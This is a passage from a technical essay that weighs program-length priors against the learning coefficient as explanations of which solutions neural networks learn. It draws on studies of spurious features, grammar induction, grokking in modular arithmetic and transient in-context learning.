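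λ is also uninformative here for another reason. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its outputs after rounding to 0 or 1, and small changes to the weights usually leave those outputs unchanged. If loss means the fraction of wrong labels, each function that appears under random sampling occupies a region whose volume stays positive at zero tolerance, so its λ is 0. The Bayesian odds between two functions that both fit then stay constant as data accumulates, as they do under a program-length prior. Training used a smoother loss, for which λ could differ between functions, but the runs stopped too early to show much about whether it did. The experiment is evidence for a bias towards compressible functions, determined by the constant terms that the learning-coefficient formula leaves out.

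### When a bit count measures learning speed

Language researchers have used another kind of description length, which comes from sending labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block uncompressed to a receiver who already has the inputs, and both train the same classifier on it. The classifier's predictions then allow the next block to be sent in fewer bits, and the process repeats. Voita and Titov used the total number of bits to study language models' internal representations in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). *What they do when in doubt* (2020) applied description length to how sequence-to-sequence networks choose between two candidate rules.

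In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether this description length predicts which of two features a network will use. The target feature always gave the right label. The spurious feature usually occurred with the target but sometimes appeared alone, in which case the label was 0. The researchers varied these counterexamples from 0 to 50% of the training set.

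In the synthetic version, a small recurrent network read sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to encode over 200,000 examples. The four target features varied widely in the number of bits they took, and ranking them by bits gives a different order from ranking them by their length as Python expressions.

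| Target feature | A Python test for it | Measured cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | `1 in s` | 290 |
| First two numbers match | `s[0] == s[1]` | 175,740 |
| Some neighbouring numbers match | `any(a == b for a, b in zip(s, s[1:]))` | 242,200 |
| First and last numbers match | `s[0] == s[-1]` | 397,640 |

Sending all the labels without a model would take only 200,000 bits. Two of the features took more because, as Lovering and colleagues explain, classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfit and made confident mistakes on the next blocks.

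The measured description length predicted behaviour well. When the target was "contains 1", the network learned to rely on it alone even when only 0.1% of the data contradicted the spurious feature. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept using the spurious feature even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

A learner with a program-length prior over Python programs would not have done that. The test for matching ends is seven characters longer than `2 in s`, or 56 bits at eight bits per character. At the lowest rate of counterexamples that Lovering and colleagues tried, 200 in 200,000 examples, even the best probabilities based on whether 2 appears would need about 2,080 extra bits to encode the labels, far more than the shorter program saves.

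The learning coefficient might have predicted the failure. This network has no built-in operation for checking whether two numbers are equal, so it has to learn a vector for each of the 50,000 numbers and a way to compare them. That may require particular values for far more weights than recognising the number 1 does. With 200,000 examples, a λ about 120 higher would offset those 2,080 bits. This is only a plausible account, because Lovering and colleagues did not estimate λ, and it doesn't explain why matching ends took more bits than matching neighbours.

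Their measure has a closer connection to λ. If the classifier were an exact Bayesian learner that updated after every label, the total code length of the labels would equal the free energy of the whole network, by the chain rule of probability, and would therefore include the λ log n term. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the related point that, for ordinary networks, the sender never transmits the model, so the code length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no separate term for the model's complexity. The measure is a description length, but it describes the labels using a particular learner. A finding that networks prefer features with a short code length means roughly that they prefer features they can learn from few examples.

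Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern in pre-trained language models. They generated 20 pairs of features for judging whether English sentences were grammatical. In one pair, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. They correlated the spurious feature's description length, relative to the target's, with the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to become almost perfect. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, so models needed fewer counterexamples when the target's description was relatively short. When the target had a shorter description than the spurious feature, models could learn it even without counterexamples.

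Pre-training changes these description lengths without changing the grammatical rule, so a program-length account has to include what the model already represents, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose. Lovering and colleagues note that their correlations don't establish causation. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the finding to reinforcement learning, which is closer to the question of proxy goals. On the geometric side, *Leveraging free energy in pretraining model selection for improved fine-tuning* (2024) found that models adapt better when good weights for the new task are concentrated near the pre-trained ones. Measuring that concentration separately for the target and the spurious feature would show how much the two approaches overlap.

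Researchers still disagree about how to measure a feature's simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several definitions, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary and the number of parameters a model needs. The paper itself uses the bit-string length of a parity, a feature that depends on whether the number of 1s among k chosen bits is odd or even.

A parity over more input bits doesn't always need a longer program. With 20 input bits, there are 190 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 7.6 bits, while specifying a set of ten takes about 17.5 bits. A parity over all 20 needs no list, so apart from the few bits needed to state k, the number of input bits in the parity, its description is shorter than that of a parity over two chosen bits. An experiment with these two parities as features could separate program length from the measures that rise with k.

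### Scoring two grammars

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring the length of a rule independently of the network. They trained transformers on sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". Every training sentence fit both the hierarchical rule, where the verb agrees with its subject ("zebra"), and the linear rule, where it agrees with the most recent noun ("yak"). Test sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swims" fit only the hierarchical rule.

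Ahuja and colleagues wrote a grammar for each rule and gave it a Bayesian score. The prior penalised grammars with more symbols and more production rules, and the likelihood measured how well the grammar fitted the training sentences. They also scored a grammar that lists the training sentence types (patterns such as determiner, singular noun, verb) and a one-state grammar that lets any word category follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so totals closer to zero are better.

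| Grammar | 120 types: prior | 120 types: fit | 120 types: total | 12 types: prior | 12 types: fit | 12 types: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The hierarchical grammar for 120 sentence types needs 38 production rules and the linear one needs 63, even though "agree with the nearest noun" sounds like the simpler instruction. Transformers trained on those types chose, almost 100% of the time, the verb form that the hierarchical rule requires. With only 12 types, they chose it about half the time, favoring neither rule. Ahuja and colleagues consider both outcomes consistent with their scores, because the hierarchical grammar scored best on 120 types and the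 one-state grammar scored best on 12.

The second match is weaker than it looks. On the 12 types, the hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one by 17 nats, or odds of about 24 million to 1, yet the transformers showed no preference between them. A network that had learned the one-state grammar would also have ignored agreement in the training sentences, and researchers could check this directly. A network that had memorised the 12 types could also show no preference on the test.

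The scores also depend on counting each sentence type once, a convention that Ahuja and colleagues took from earlier work on human language learning. The transformers saw 50,000 sentences, and counting every one would multiply the fit terms but leave the priors unchanged. On the 120 types, the linear grammar fits better by 23, so it would overtake the hierarchical grammar after about 11 passes through the types, or 1,300 sentences. By 50,000 sentences, the list of types would beat both, because they give some probability to sentences that never appear. The score therefore predicts the hierarchical rule only if repeats don't count as new evidence. The same freedom in choosing n weakens predictions from the learning coefficient.

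The experiment doesn't separate λ from grammar length either. If the grammar itself were the model being trained, its free probabilities would be the parameters to fit, and the hierarchical grammar has fewer of them in both cases (13 against 22 for the 120 types, and 6 against 8 for the 12 types). The λ of a transformer that implements the grammar could differ, and nobody has reported an estimate for these networks.

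Estimating a rule's LLC might be difficult, because one network can contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues studied this in a related task, turning statements into questions. They took a partly trained transformer that followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of test sentences and removed selected attention heads. Removing one set of heads left a network that always followed the rule, and removing another set left one that never did. Both smaller networks could still be found late in training, although the full network had moved towards the hierarchical rule. An LLC estimated at the full network's weights would describe the mixture, so it couldn't be assigned to either rule alone.

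The training objective also mattered in that task. Transformers trained to predict every word of the statement and question followed the hierarchical rule on about 76% of test sentences. With the other objectives, which scored only the question or part of it, the best average across the settings tried was 60%. The rule for forming a question was the same throughout. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict whole sentences benefits from representing their structure anyway, so it needs little extra to follow the hierarchical rule. Carlsmith's argument about pointers has the same form. But changing which words count towards the loss also changes λ, so this result is compatible with either measure.

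### More data and the switch between features

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) tests how the preferred feature changes with the amount of data. It treats learning as a search for the shortest two-part code. As the data grows, a learner should switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the better fit saves more bits than the longer hypothesis adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved through the same sequence of features as the best two-part codes.

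The theory also explains why more data can either help or hurt. More data helps when the complex feature is the reliable one, because it rules out the shortcut. It can hurt when the complex feature is an unreliable cue from the environment that improves the fit, since a small training set can prevent the network from learning that cue.

This is better evidence for description length than a single choice between two cues, because the theory predicts a whole sequence of switches. But the learning coefficient also predicts switches from simple to complex solutions, sometimes at nearly the same sample sizes. Separating the two accounts would require measuring the odds between features well before each switch.

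### Description length as the training objective

If ordinary training already favoured short descriptions, adding an explicit penalty on length should make little difference. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this on six formal languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. The languages included strings of the form aⁿbⁿ (a's followed by an equal number of b's), nested parentheses, addition formulas and a small fragment of English. For each language, the researchers had a small recurrent network, called a golden network, that reproduced the correct probabilities exactly or almost exactly.

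Abudy and colleagues sought to minimise the total length of a two-part code. One part describes the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 has a short code, while 0.02234 has a longer one because it becomes 1,117/50,000. Gradient descent can't minimise this length, so they used a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps those with better scores. They compared this objective with the two standard penalties on weight size, L1 (the sum of absolute values) and L2 (the sum of squares), and with no penalty apart from a cap on total length.

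For nested parentheses, the search with the length objective kept a 113-bit network whose test loss was within 0.1% of the optimum. With an L2 penalty, the search ended with a 1,140-bit network whose test loss was 10.7% above the optimum. For the English fragment, the search with no penalty ended with a test loss 39.4% above the optimum. Restricting mutations to weights and biases reduced some of these gaps, but the length objective still performed best overall.

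However, the length objective did not always keep the exact solution. For strings with two kinds of bracket, it selected a 327-bit network with a test loss 2.0% above the optimum, although the weights-only search had found a 490-bit network with no measurable gap. The selected network was 163 bits shorter and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. If that 9-bit difference grew in proportion to the data, the 490-bit network would give the shorter total description with about 19 times as many training strings.

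Gradient descent is more relevant to predictions about ordinary training. Abudy and colleagues started training from the golden weights for three languages, so these runs test whether gradient descent keeps a short solution, not whether it can find one. Each cell below gives the approximate length of the weights and the gap between test loss and the optimum.

| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
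|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 274 bits, 0.1% | 5,524 bits, 0.2% | 5,854 bits, 0.5% | 5,610 bits, 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 599 bits, 0.0% | 20,043 bits, 0.1% | 20,541 bits, 0.9% | 19,909 bits, 2.1% |
| Nested parentheses | 148 bits, 0.8% | 4,876 bits, 1.0% | 5,138 bits, 5.0% | 4,874 bits, 4.4% |

In most cases, training made the description of the weights 20 to 40 times longer, so gradient descent does not minimise this kind of description length. Training can also fail to find short solutions. Abudy and colleagues cite earlier work by Lan and colleagues in which another type of recurrent network, trained on aⁿbⁿ with L1 or L2 regularisation, failed to learn the correct rule even though weights that implement it existed.

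But the increase in length exaggerates how much the networks changed. If a weight moves from 1/2 to 0.5003, its fraction becomes 5,003/10,000 and its code grows several times longer, even if the output hardly changes. The code length that λ governs would not increase for a movement with so little effect on the loss. With no penalty, the test gap rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The larger increases came with L1 and L2 penalties, used at a single strength that may have been too high for these small networks.

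Small gaps don't prove that the networks kept the exact rule either. The aⁿbⁿ test weights each string by its true probability, and strings with n above 20 have a combined probability of 0.08%. A network could lose the ability to count beyond 20 with little effect on its score. Measuring accuracy only on long strings would show whether gradient descent had replaced counting with an approximation.

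The learning coefficient λ gives exact fractions no special status, since the posterior favours regions of weights and not individual points. It therefore predicts some drift within the region around the golden weights. The runs without a penalty are consistent with this, since they lowered the total training loss by less than 3 bits, which could come from fitting random variation in the sample. It is uncertain whether they stayed in the same region, because Abudy and colleagues estimated neither the LLC nor the loss along the way. If a trained network had a much lower LLC than the golden network and failed on long strings, that would mean training had replaced a short exact rule with a more degenerate approximation.

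## Memorising and generalising in modular arithmetic

Small networks trained on arithmetic often produce correct answers for every training example long before they do so for any others. In the standard task, the network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1 for some prime number p, and must output a + b modulo p, the remainder when the sum is divided by p. With p = 53, for example, 30 and 40 give 17. There are 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible input pairs in this case, and the network trains on only some of them.

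575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs, includes a one-layer transformer trained on 1,404 of these pairs. Its training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 93 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), but its accuracy on the remaining pairs did not pass 90% until epoch 1,637. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

The usual explanation involves two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly. A memorising solution stores the training answers in a table. A generalising solution computes the sum, typically by treating each number as an angle, so that adding angles wraps around the circle just as addition wraps around at p. Because the table gets longer with every training example, program length and the learning coefficient can both predict that the generalising solution is favoured once there is enough data, but they predict different amounts of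 data for the switch.

### The cost of a table

Storing one answer takes log₂ 53, or about 5.7 bits, if the inputs are already known. The rule can be written in Python as `(a + b) % 53`, which has 12 characters, or 96 bits at eight bits per character. Even if we allow a generous 200 bits for the rule, a table of stored answers is longer once it holds 35 examples, about 1.2% of all pairs.

Beyond that point, each new example multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 53. A table of 1,404 answers costs about 8,000 bits, so a program-length prior would not favour memorising the 575-label training set at any stage. The network did memorise it, at least for a time. That alone doesn't refute the prior, because gradient descent may find the table first if it is easier to reach. A fair test has to look at the solution the network settles on by the end of training.

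### How much data networks need

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay determines whether a network memorises the answers or learns the rule. A network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore comes to favour whichever solution reaches a given confidence with smaller weights. A memorised table needs larger weights as it stores more answers, but the rule doesn't. The two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and above that size training should favour the rule.

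As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but generalising networks did not. Varma and colleagues then trained networks on all the pairs, so that the networks learned the rule, and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This happened at almost the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. This "ungrokking" is better evidence about preference than ordinary grokking, because these networks had already learned the rule and then lost it.

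Most of these experiments used p = 113, which has 12,769 pairs. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples to find ones evenly balanced between the two solutions. They describe this range as somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six networks ended with middling test accuracy. The critical size is therefore below 1,500, but probably not by a large factor. By the program-length calculation, a 200-bit rule should be favoured over memorising after 30 examples. The rule would have to be about 10,000 bits long for the two solutions to be equal in length at 1,500 examples.

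More recent experiments also use far more than 30 examples. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs at p = 97, and they note that networks trained on larger fractions generalise without the delay. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) used 40% of the pairs at p = 53, and only 168 of 500 networks grokked.

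These training sets don't locate the critical size, though, because a network that fails to grok might have done so with more training. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria found that halving the data roughly quadruples the time to generalise, across 384 configurations of a different kind of network. We wouldn't know how long to train a network on 35 examples before concluding that it won't generalise.

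A defender of program length could argue that Python is the wrong language for measuring the rule. A network has no built-in remainder operation and has to build one from multiplications and sums, so the rule may take 10,000 bits to encode in a network. This is a fair reply, but it chooses the language after seeing the result. It also implies a prediction about other primes that the learning coefficient contradicts.

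### Learning coefficients of tables and rules

The first estimates of λ for this task came from a hackathon. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, applied the sampling method of Lau and colleagues to one-layer networks at primes p up to 53. For networks that had learned the rule, the estimate was close to 8p and hardly depended on how many separate copies of the angle computation a network had learned. At p = 53, networks learned from 4 to 7 copies, but their estimates stayed within about 10% of one another.

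For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on made-up operations with random answers, where there was no rule to find. Up to p = 25, the estimate was almost exactly 0.8p² plus a constant. Since 80% of the pairs were in the training set, each stored answer added about 1 to the estimate. At larger p the networks were too small to memorise well and the pattern broke down. (The post defines its coefficient as twice the exponent λ, so these figures may need halving, but that would not change the comparison between them.)

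These estimates also imply a critical dataset size. If a table's coefficient equals the number of stored answers and the rule's is 8p, the two are equal at 8p examples, which is 424 at p = 53 and 904 at p = 113. The figure of 904 is much closer to the result of Varma and colleagues than 30 is. The comparison is still rough because it extends the table estimates far beyond p = 25, ignores the constant, and applies them to a different architecture.

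Measuring the critical number of examples at several primes would be a stronger test, because the two accounts predict opposite trends. The length of the rule's program hardly changes with p, while each stored answer takes slightly more bits as p grows. If the program's length is fixed, the critical number should fall by about 26% between p = 53 and p = 211, whatever that length is. The learning-coefficient estimates imply that it should rise fourfold. A defender of description length could explain the rise by counting the weights that represent each of the p numbers, but that would be measuring the code length of the weights, which λ governs.

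### Formulas for a quadratic network

In 2026, researchers derived λ for the memorising and generalising solutions in a network simple enough for exact analysis. The network has 2p inputs, two of which are switched on to indicate a and b. Each of its K hidden neurons adds the two corresponding weights and squares the sum, and a second layer combines the squares into p outputs, one for each possible answer. The researchers interpret grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high λ to a generalising region with a lower one.

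The memorising formula describes early training, when the second layer has fitted the labels and the first layer has barely moved. It is derived with the first layer frozen, which makes the network a linear regression on K fixed features. Then λ is half the number of second-layer weights that can affect the outputs independently, which is between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK.

In the generalising formula, both layers vary. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four doesn't change the network's output, which removes one direction per neuron. Each neuron therefore has 3p − 1 directions left, so λ is ½K(3p − 1) for K neurons.

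The main experiments used p = 53 and K = 1,024, with 40% of the pairs (about 1,123) for training. The last two rows of the table come from counting outputs, as explained below it.

| Quantity | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Most that the training pairs can constrain | ½ × 53 × 1,123 | 29,760 |
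| Most that all pairs can constrain | ½ × 53 × 2,809 | 74,439 |

Taken at face value, the formulas give the generalising solution a complexity about three times the upper bound for the memorising solution. The interpretation of grokking requires the generalising solution to be less complex than the memorising one.

For memorising, the formula's true value is its upper bound, so the lower bound is not useful. On the pair (a, b), a neuron outputs (u_a + v_b)², where u and v are its incoming weights. Sums and differences of such squares can single out any one pair, so the outputs of randomly chosen neurons are linearly independent as long as there are no more neurons than pairs. Here there are 1,024 neurons and 1,123 pairs, so every second-layer weight contributes to λ, which is 27,136.

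Freezing the first layer also makes the comparison unequal. If the first layer can vary, a memorising network has more ways to change its outputs, so its λ can only be higher than 27,136. Some of the gap between the formulas is therefore due to which weights they include rather than what the network has learned.

The generalising value of 80,896 is too high for this task. Each pair gives the network 53 outputs to match, so where the loss behaves like a sum of squares, a pair can add at most 53/2 to λ, and all 2,809 pairs can add at most 74,439. The formula assumes that every change in the network's quadratic function affects its outputs on the data. The appendix checks this assumption for an example with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. But in modular addition, two different values of a are never switched on together, so the data don't constrain parts of the function that would matter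 only if they were. For either solution, the training pairs alone can add at most 29,760. The unfrozen memorising solution's λ should lie between 27,136 and 29,760, and the formulas don't determine whether the generalising solution's λ is lower.

The researchers call the generalising formula a generic reference value. They add that λ can be lower in a network that effectively uses only some of its neurons, where it should be ½(3p − 1), or 79, for each distinct neuron in use. A network with at most 343 distinct neurons in use would then have a λ below 27,136.

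However, this count includes no contribution to λ from the idle neurons. If an idle neuron has nonzero incoming weights, its 53 outgoing weights must all stay near zero, which adds 26.5 to λ. In the frozen formula, a memorising neuron adds the same amount. Switching neurons off is therefore not enough to make the generalising solution simpler.

Overlap between neurons could have this effect. In a grokked network, many neurons respond to the same few frequencies, so a change to one neuron can cancel a change to another. The formula rules this out by assuming that the neurons are unrelated. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimate of 8p, which is only 424 at p = 53, suggests that such overlap can have a large effect, although the two sets of figures come from different networks.

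### Estimates during training

The researchers found that the final estimated LLC grew in proportion to both p and K, as the generalising formula predicts. They could not test whether its size matched the formula, because changing the sampler's settings on a single trained network moved the estimate by orders of magnitude. The settings they chose multiply the average rise in loss by 30, so an estimate of 80,896 would have required a rise of about 2,700 per example.

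The widest networks had the highest LLC, even though networks of every width learned the same rule and the program for that rule does not get longer as the network gets wider. Panickssery and Vaintrob found only a slight increase in larger networks, so the size of the effect depends on the architecture or the method. Both results count against reading an LLC as the complexity of a rule. They don't count against the learning coefficient as a predictor of what training selects, because memorising and generalising solutions compete inside one network of fixed width.

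The researchers also tracked the LLC estimate through training across 100 random seeds. After training accuracy levelled off, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined while test accuracy climbed. The estimate uses only training data, so its fall is a sign of generalisation that doesn't require the test set. A reader of Panickssery and Vaintrob's post had objected that, in similar curves there, the LLC might simply be responding to the falling training loss. The 2026 runs partly address this objection, because most of the fall in training loss came before the LLC peaked.

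Shrinking weights are another possible explanation. Kataria found that the overall size of the weights fell steadily during the transition. In a quadratic network, a random change of fixed size raises the loss less when the weights are smaller, which would lower the LLC estimate even if the exponent λ stayed the same. While test accuracy was rising, the LLC estimate fell together with the total curvature of the loss, as shrinking weights would cause.

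After both accuracies had levelled off, the curvature began to rise while the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau. Shrinking weights alone would not explain this, so it is the best evidence in these runs that the LLC estimate captures something besides weight scale. The network was also changing how it implemented the same rule, with λ apparently falling while program length stayed fixed. But whether the network would memorise or generalise was already settled by then, so this late fall can't have caused the outcome.

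### Why networks memorise first

Neither measure of simplicity explains why a network should memorise the table before learning the rule. Having enough capacity to store the table doesn't explain it either. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that small transformers could store about 0.785 bits of random data per parameter. For modular division at p = 113 with half the pairs, the table takes about 43,300 bits, which should fit in a network of roughly 55,000 parameters. Yet networks with more than enough capacity often learned the rule without memorising the table first.

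The delay appeared only in larger networks, and Song and Ye explain it as a race between memorising and learning the rule. They timed how long each network took to learn the rule and to memorise an equal quantity of random labels. Memorising gets much faster as the table takes up less of the network's capacity, falling on their fitted curve from about 3,100 epochs when the table fills half the capacity to about 37 when it fills a tenth. Learning the rule also gets faster, but less steeply. Consistent grokking began near the network size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule.

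Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, although the predictions were typically 48% too high. Song and Ye extended the fitted curves to larger primes and predicted that no network of any size would show the delay consistently beyond about p = 168. The delay persisted in a few cases up to p = 191, but at 193, 197 and 199 no network size they tried showed it in all ten runs. A weakness of the method is that the time to learn the rule comes from ordinary training, during which the network may also be memorising.

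If either the memorising or the generalising solution appears first because it is learned faster, it need not be the simpler one by any measure. Similarly, an agent that adopts a proxy goal early in training may have done so because the proxy was quick to learn, and its goal could still change later.

Lakkapragada tried to predict the delay from free energy. The idea comes from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. For each of the 168 networks that grokked, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition, computed the change in free energy, and compared it with the logarithm of the delay. The fitted line had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as support, but the points scattered widely around it. However, the paper's formula implies a positive slope if its temperature constant is positive, so it is unclear what the result supports.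 In a second experiment, on a different small model, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

Even a clean result would be hard to interpret, because λ and the loss describe the memorising and generalising solutions but not the barrier between them. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. If training works the same way, a network may take a long time to move to a much better solution when the barrier is high. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

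A footnote in the same paper reports that, on a task of fitting sine waves, a wide network that memorised had a lower LLC than a simple regression model that generalised. The two models had different architectures, so a single training run could not have chosen between them. But the result shows that the LLC can't rank solutions from different architectures by how well they generalise.

### The algorithmic complexity of the weights

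In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked grokking with a measure closer to Kolmogorov complexity, the size of a network after lossy compression. In regularised networks, this size rose as they memorised and fell sharply as they generalised. An unregularised network never generalised and stayed complex. The LLC rises and falls in the same way during grokking, and the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, because a compressed network is a code for weights.

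Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, measured the complexity of a network's weights using small Turing machines. They sorted each layer's weights into four levels, cut the grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and looked up how often random small machines produce each block. Blocks produced often count as simple, and repeats of a block add little to the total. In a 48-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97, total complexity stayed high during memorisation and dropped as the network generalised. Shrinking all the weights uniformly can't explain the drop, because the four levels depend only on the order of the weights.

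This measure also describes patterns in the weights. Shuffling a trained network's hidden neurons into a less regular order would raise it without changing the function the network computes or its LLC. The measure is therefore distinct from both λ and the program length of the rule. Tracking it and the LLC on the same checkpoints would show whether their trends ever differ, but Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the transformer's LLC.

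Zhang and colleagues instead built a separate model in which the learning coefficient λ and the code length are both easy to calculate. It learns a p × p grid of weights and deletes any weight below a threshold. Memorising uses the whole grid, while the rule for addition needs only the diagonal. Each surviving weight adds half a unit to λ, so λ is about p²/2 for memorising and p/2 for the rule, or roughly 4,700 and 49 at p = 97. Each surviving weight also adds a fixed number of bits to the code length. Both measures are proportional to the number of surviving weights, so their agreement in this model is not evidence that they agree in a transformer. Zhang and colleagues present the model as a source of hypotheses and call its λ a proxy.

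Zhang and colleagues also make a mistake in explaining the switch. They assume that the table fits perfectly and the rule has a small remaining loss ε, so the rule's disadvantage is nε and the table's is proportional to (p² − p) ln n. They conclude that the rule takes over as n grows, but with a fixed ε the preference shifts from the rule at small n to the table at large n, as in the crossovers described earlier. The rule can be preferred at large n only if its remaining loss shrinks towards zero during training, in which case the switch depends on how fast the network reduces that loss.

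## In-context learning, where both measures have been applied to the same kind of switch

Networks can also switch from a general rule to a memorised table, the reverse of what happens in grokking. In-context learning is a network's ability to infer a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In 2023, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reported that this ability can emerge during training and then fade as the network comes to rely on information stored in its weights. Two groups have since explained the same kind of switch, one with the learning coefficient and the other with the compressed length of a program.

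### Recalling a task or working it out

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression setup that Raventós and colleagues introduced. A task is a list t of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is y = t·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.125. The transformer reads 16 pairs (x, y) from one task and predicts each y from the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers draw a pool of M tasks, and every training sequence uses a task from that pool. Each sequence has new inputs and noise, so the network never sees the same sequence twice.

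Two predictors matter here. Each one estimates the task from the pairs so far and multiplies the estimate by the next x. Ridge regression, the generalising predictor, uses

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs, Y lists the earlier outputs and I is the identity matrix. The pool doesn't appear in this formula, so it works equally well for new tasks. The memorising predictor averages the stored tasks t₁, …, t_M, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs:

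t̂ = Σ w_m t_m / Σ w_m, with w_m = exp( −Σ (y_j − t_m·x_j)² / 2σ² ).

For example, suppose tasks are single numbers and the pool contains only 1 and 3. For a new task, 1.5, the network receives the pair x = 1, y = 1.5. The memorising predictor estimates 1.00, because 1 fits far better than 3, and it still estimates 1.00 after ten such pairs. Ridge regression estimates 1.33 after one pair and 1.48 after ten.

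The memorising predictor is a Bayesian average over the M tasks in the pool. Training tasks all come from that pool, so its training loss is the lowest possible. Ridge regression is a Bayesian average over the whole Gaussian distribution of tasks, and its training loss is higher by an amount that shrinks as M grows but never reaches zero. Ridge regression therefore differs from a proxy goal that fits the training data perfectly, and the relevant prediction is the crossover between a simpler solution and one that fits better.

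### The learning-coefficient account

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. They tracked the error on new tasks, which is low when a network behaves like ridge regression. For pools of 16 to 128 tasks, this error fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the memorising predictor. Networks trained on the smallest pools memorised directly. Those trained on 362 or more tasks approached ridge regression and stayed close to it until training ended at step 150,000.

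| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge regression |

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch as a crossover in free energy, where ridge regression has the lower λ and the memorising solution has the lower loss. A larger pool should raise the memorising solution's λ and reduce its advantage in loss, both of which delay the switch. With a very small pool, the memorising solution should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so there is no reason to expect the network to approach ridge regression at all.

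To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of each fully trained network. They treated networks trained on small pools as examples of the memorising solution and those trained on very large pools as examples of ridge regression. The estimates for the memorising solution rose with the pool size M and passed the estimate for ridge regression at about the pool size where transience began, as the explanation requires. However, they levelled off above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues found surprising. They suggest that those networks may only approximate the memorising predictor.

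The plateau makes the later part of the table hard to explain. Between 32 and 128 tasks, the step with the lowest error rose 4.6-fold. If the gap in λ stopped growing at 32 tasks, the shrinking loss gap must account for the whole increase. But by a rough calculation, the memorising predictor needs less than one extra example to identify a task among 128 rather than 32, which reduces the loss gap by less than a quarter. The crossover formula would then predict that the step rises by about a third at most.

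Estimates made during training were also mixed. For some pool sizes, the LLC spiked around when the network began to leave ridge regression, which fits a move to a more complex solution. For larger pools the spike was weak or absent, though a decline in the LLC across all the networks may have hidden it. The sampling had also not converged for some of the smallest pools, where memorising should be the simpler solution.

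The ridge estimate is also hard to use in a comparison at M = 64, because it comes from networks trained on very large pools of tasks. λ depends on the data distribution, so a fair comparison needs the λ of ridge regression on sequences from the 64 tasks. That λ may not be well defined, because a network can reduce its loss on those sequences by moving away from ridge regression, and the sampler might do the same.

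### The program-length account

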